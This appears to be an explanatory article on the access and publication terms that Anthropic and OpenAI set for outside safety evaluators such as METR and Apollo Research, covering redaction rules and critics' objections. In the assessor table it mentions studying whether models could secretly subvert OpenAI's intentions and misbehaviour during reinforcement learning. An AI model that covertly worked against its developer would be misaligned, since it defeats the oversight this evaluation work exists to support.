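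Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact certain information. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic adds that Anthropic defined the permitted categories of redaction in advance, and that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the assessment team's work.

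These terms were negotiated. Reuters' sources said that both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Its terms differ for each:

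| Assessor | Subject | Some of the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly subvert OpenAI's intentions | Six people for four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff they can freely talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no public results about models used only internally |
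| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the assessment, OpenAI provides source code, training data, monitoring records and versions of a model saved during training. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

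Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company influence over evidence that might reveal an unexpected problem.

The evaluator could make redactions easier to trust by publishing a cryptographic commitment to each removed passage. A regulator or court that later obtained the passage could check that nobody had rewritten it. Readers would still not know what the passage said, but the company would know that someone might later compare it with the published conclusion.

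Critics have mostly objected to other limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Von Arx notes that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. thezvi welcomes the assessments but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

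Enclaves and proofs would do little to resolve these objections. They can protect a model's weights while an auditor tests it, but the critics want evaluators to read messages, question staff and choose what to investigate. An owner could allow all this without giving anyone a copy of the weights, although some of the messages would probably describe the architecture.
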